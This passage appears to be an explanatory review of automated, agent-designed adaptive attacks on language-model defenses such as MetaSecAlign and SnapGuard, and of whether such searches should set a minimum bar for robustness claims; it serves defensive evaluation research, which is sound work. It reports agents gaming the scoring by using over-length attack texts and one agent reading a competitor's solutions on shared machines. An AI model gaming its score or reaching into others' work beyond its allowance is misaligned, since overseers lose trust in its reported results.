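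Most of the progress came from combining existing algorithms and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stuck search moving again. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and internet access, its final loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole collection (lower is better for the attacker). The agents therefore depended heavily on published algorithms.

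The agents also exploited the scoring. In one run, after about 95 versions, the agent began using longer attack texts than the rules allowed and trying many random starting points. Its training score improved, but its results on held-out targets didn't. Another agent looked at a competing agent's solutions on the same computers, so the researchers stopped the run and rolled it back to an earlier point.

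### A search as the minimum bar

*Claudini* proposes such searches as the minimum test for any new defense, and argues that a defense that fails one can't credibly be called robust. This requirement is reasonable because many developers ran weak tests by using existing attacks badly, and these agents are good at combining and tuning existing attacks. A successful attack is also easy for others to verify, whether a person or an agent designed it.

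However, the experiments support a narrower claim than the proposal. The algorithms that broke MetaSecAlign came from a search that never used it, so they are better general-purpose attacks, closer to a new AutoAttack than to an attack designed for one defense. Hand-designed attacks often worked because someone found the weak part of a defense and chose a new objective to exploit it. In *Claudini*'s experiments, the researchers supplied the objective and the agents only improved the search.

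A minimum standard would also need a precise definition. The best algorithm from one agent, GLM-5.1, did worse than an existing algorithm that had been tuned in the ordinary way. A developer could choose such a weak agent, give it little computation and truthfully report that the defense survived. The standard would therefore have to specify the agent, its starting collection of attacks, the budget and the number of runs. It would also have to require checks on held-out cases, because agents exploit scoring rules.

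Such a standard would go out of date quickly. A defense that withstood one agent might fail against its successor a few months later, so scores from different dates would not be comparable unless someone retested the older defenses with the newer agent. RobustBench has the same problem with new attacks, but coding agents change faster than AutoAttack has. *Claudini*'s algorithms also need the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them directly on a closed system.

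### How much of the 2020 claim is left

Adaptive attacks can now be automated against some defenses. Automated searches adapted their attacks to SnapGuard and other agent defenses within a few attempts, and language models wrote working attacks on more than a third of the real image defenses in AutoAdvExBench.

Tramèr and colleagues also claimed that no tool would be able to evaluate defenses comprehensively, and this claim has held up better. The agents of 2025 failed to repair masked gradients, the task on which human attackers had been most inventive. People also still do much of the work around a search, including deciding what the attacker may change, noticing when an agent is exploiting the score, and working out why an attack succeeded, as Du and colleagues did with the tool descriptions. Newer agents may take over some of this work, but the results so far don't show it.

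### When the automated attacker fails

The stronger an automated attacker is, the more its failure to break a defense suggests that the defense is robust. If, for illustration, 80% of new defenses are breakable and the attacker breaks 37% of those, roughly the best ensemble's score on real code, then the chance that a surviving defense is breakable falls only from 80% to 72%. If the attacker could break 95% of breakable defenses, the chance would fall to 17%.

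Evaluators should therefore test an automated attacker before treating its failure to break a defense as evidence of robustness. They can run it on defenses that people have already broken, preferably ones too recent to be in its training data. They can also plant a weakness in the new defense and check whether the attacker finds it, as Zimmermann and colleagues did for image classifiers. Plotting successes against the number of attempts would show whether new successes had leveled off or were still accumulating when the budget ran out.

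Two agents that search in the same way are likely to miss the same attacks, so the second agent's failure to break a defense adds little evidence that the defense is robust. In the *Claudini* experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same central idea for their best algorithms, even though they come from different companies.
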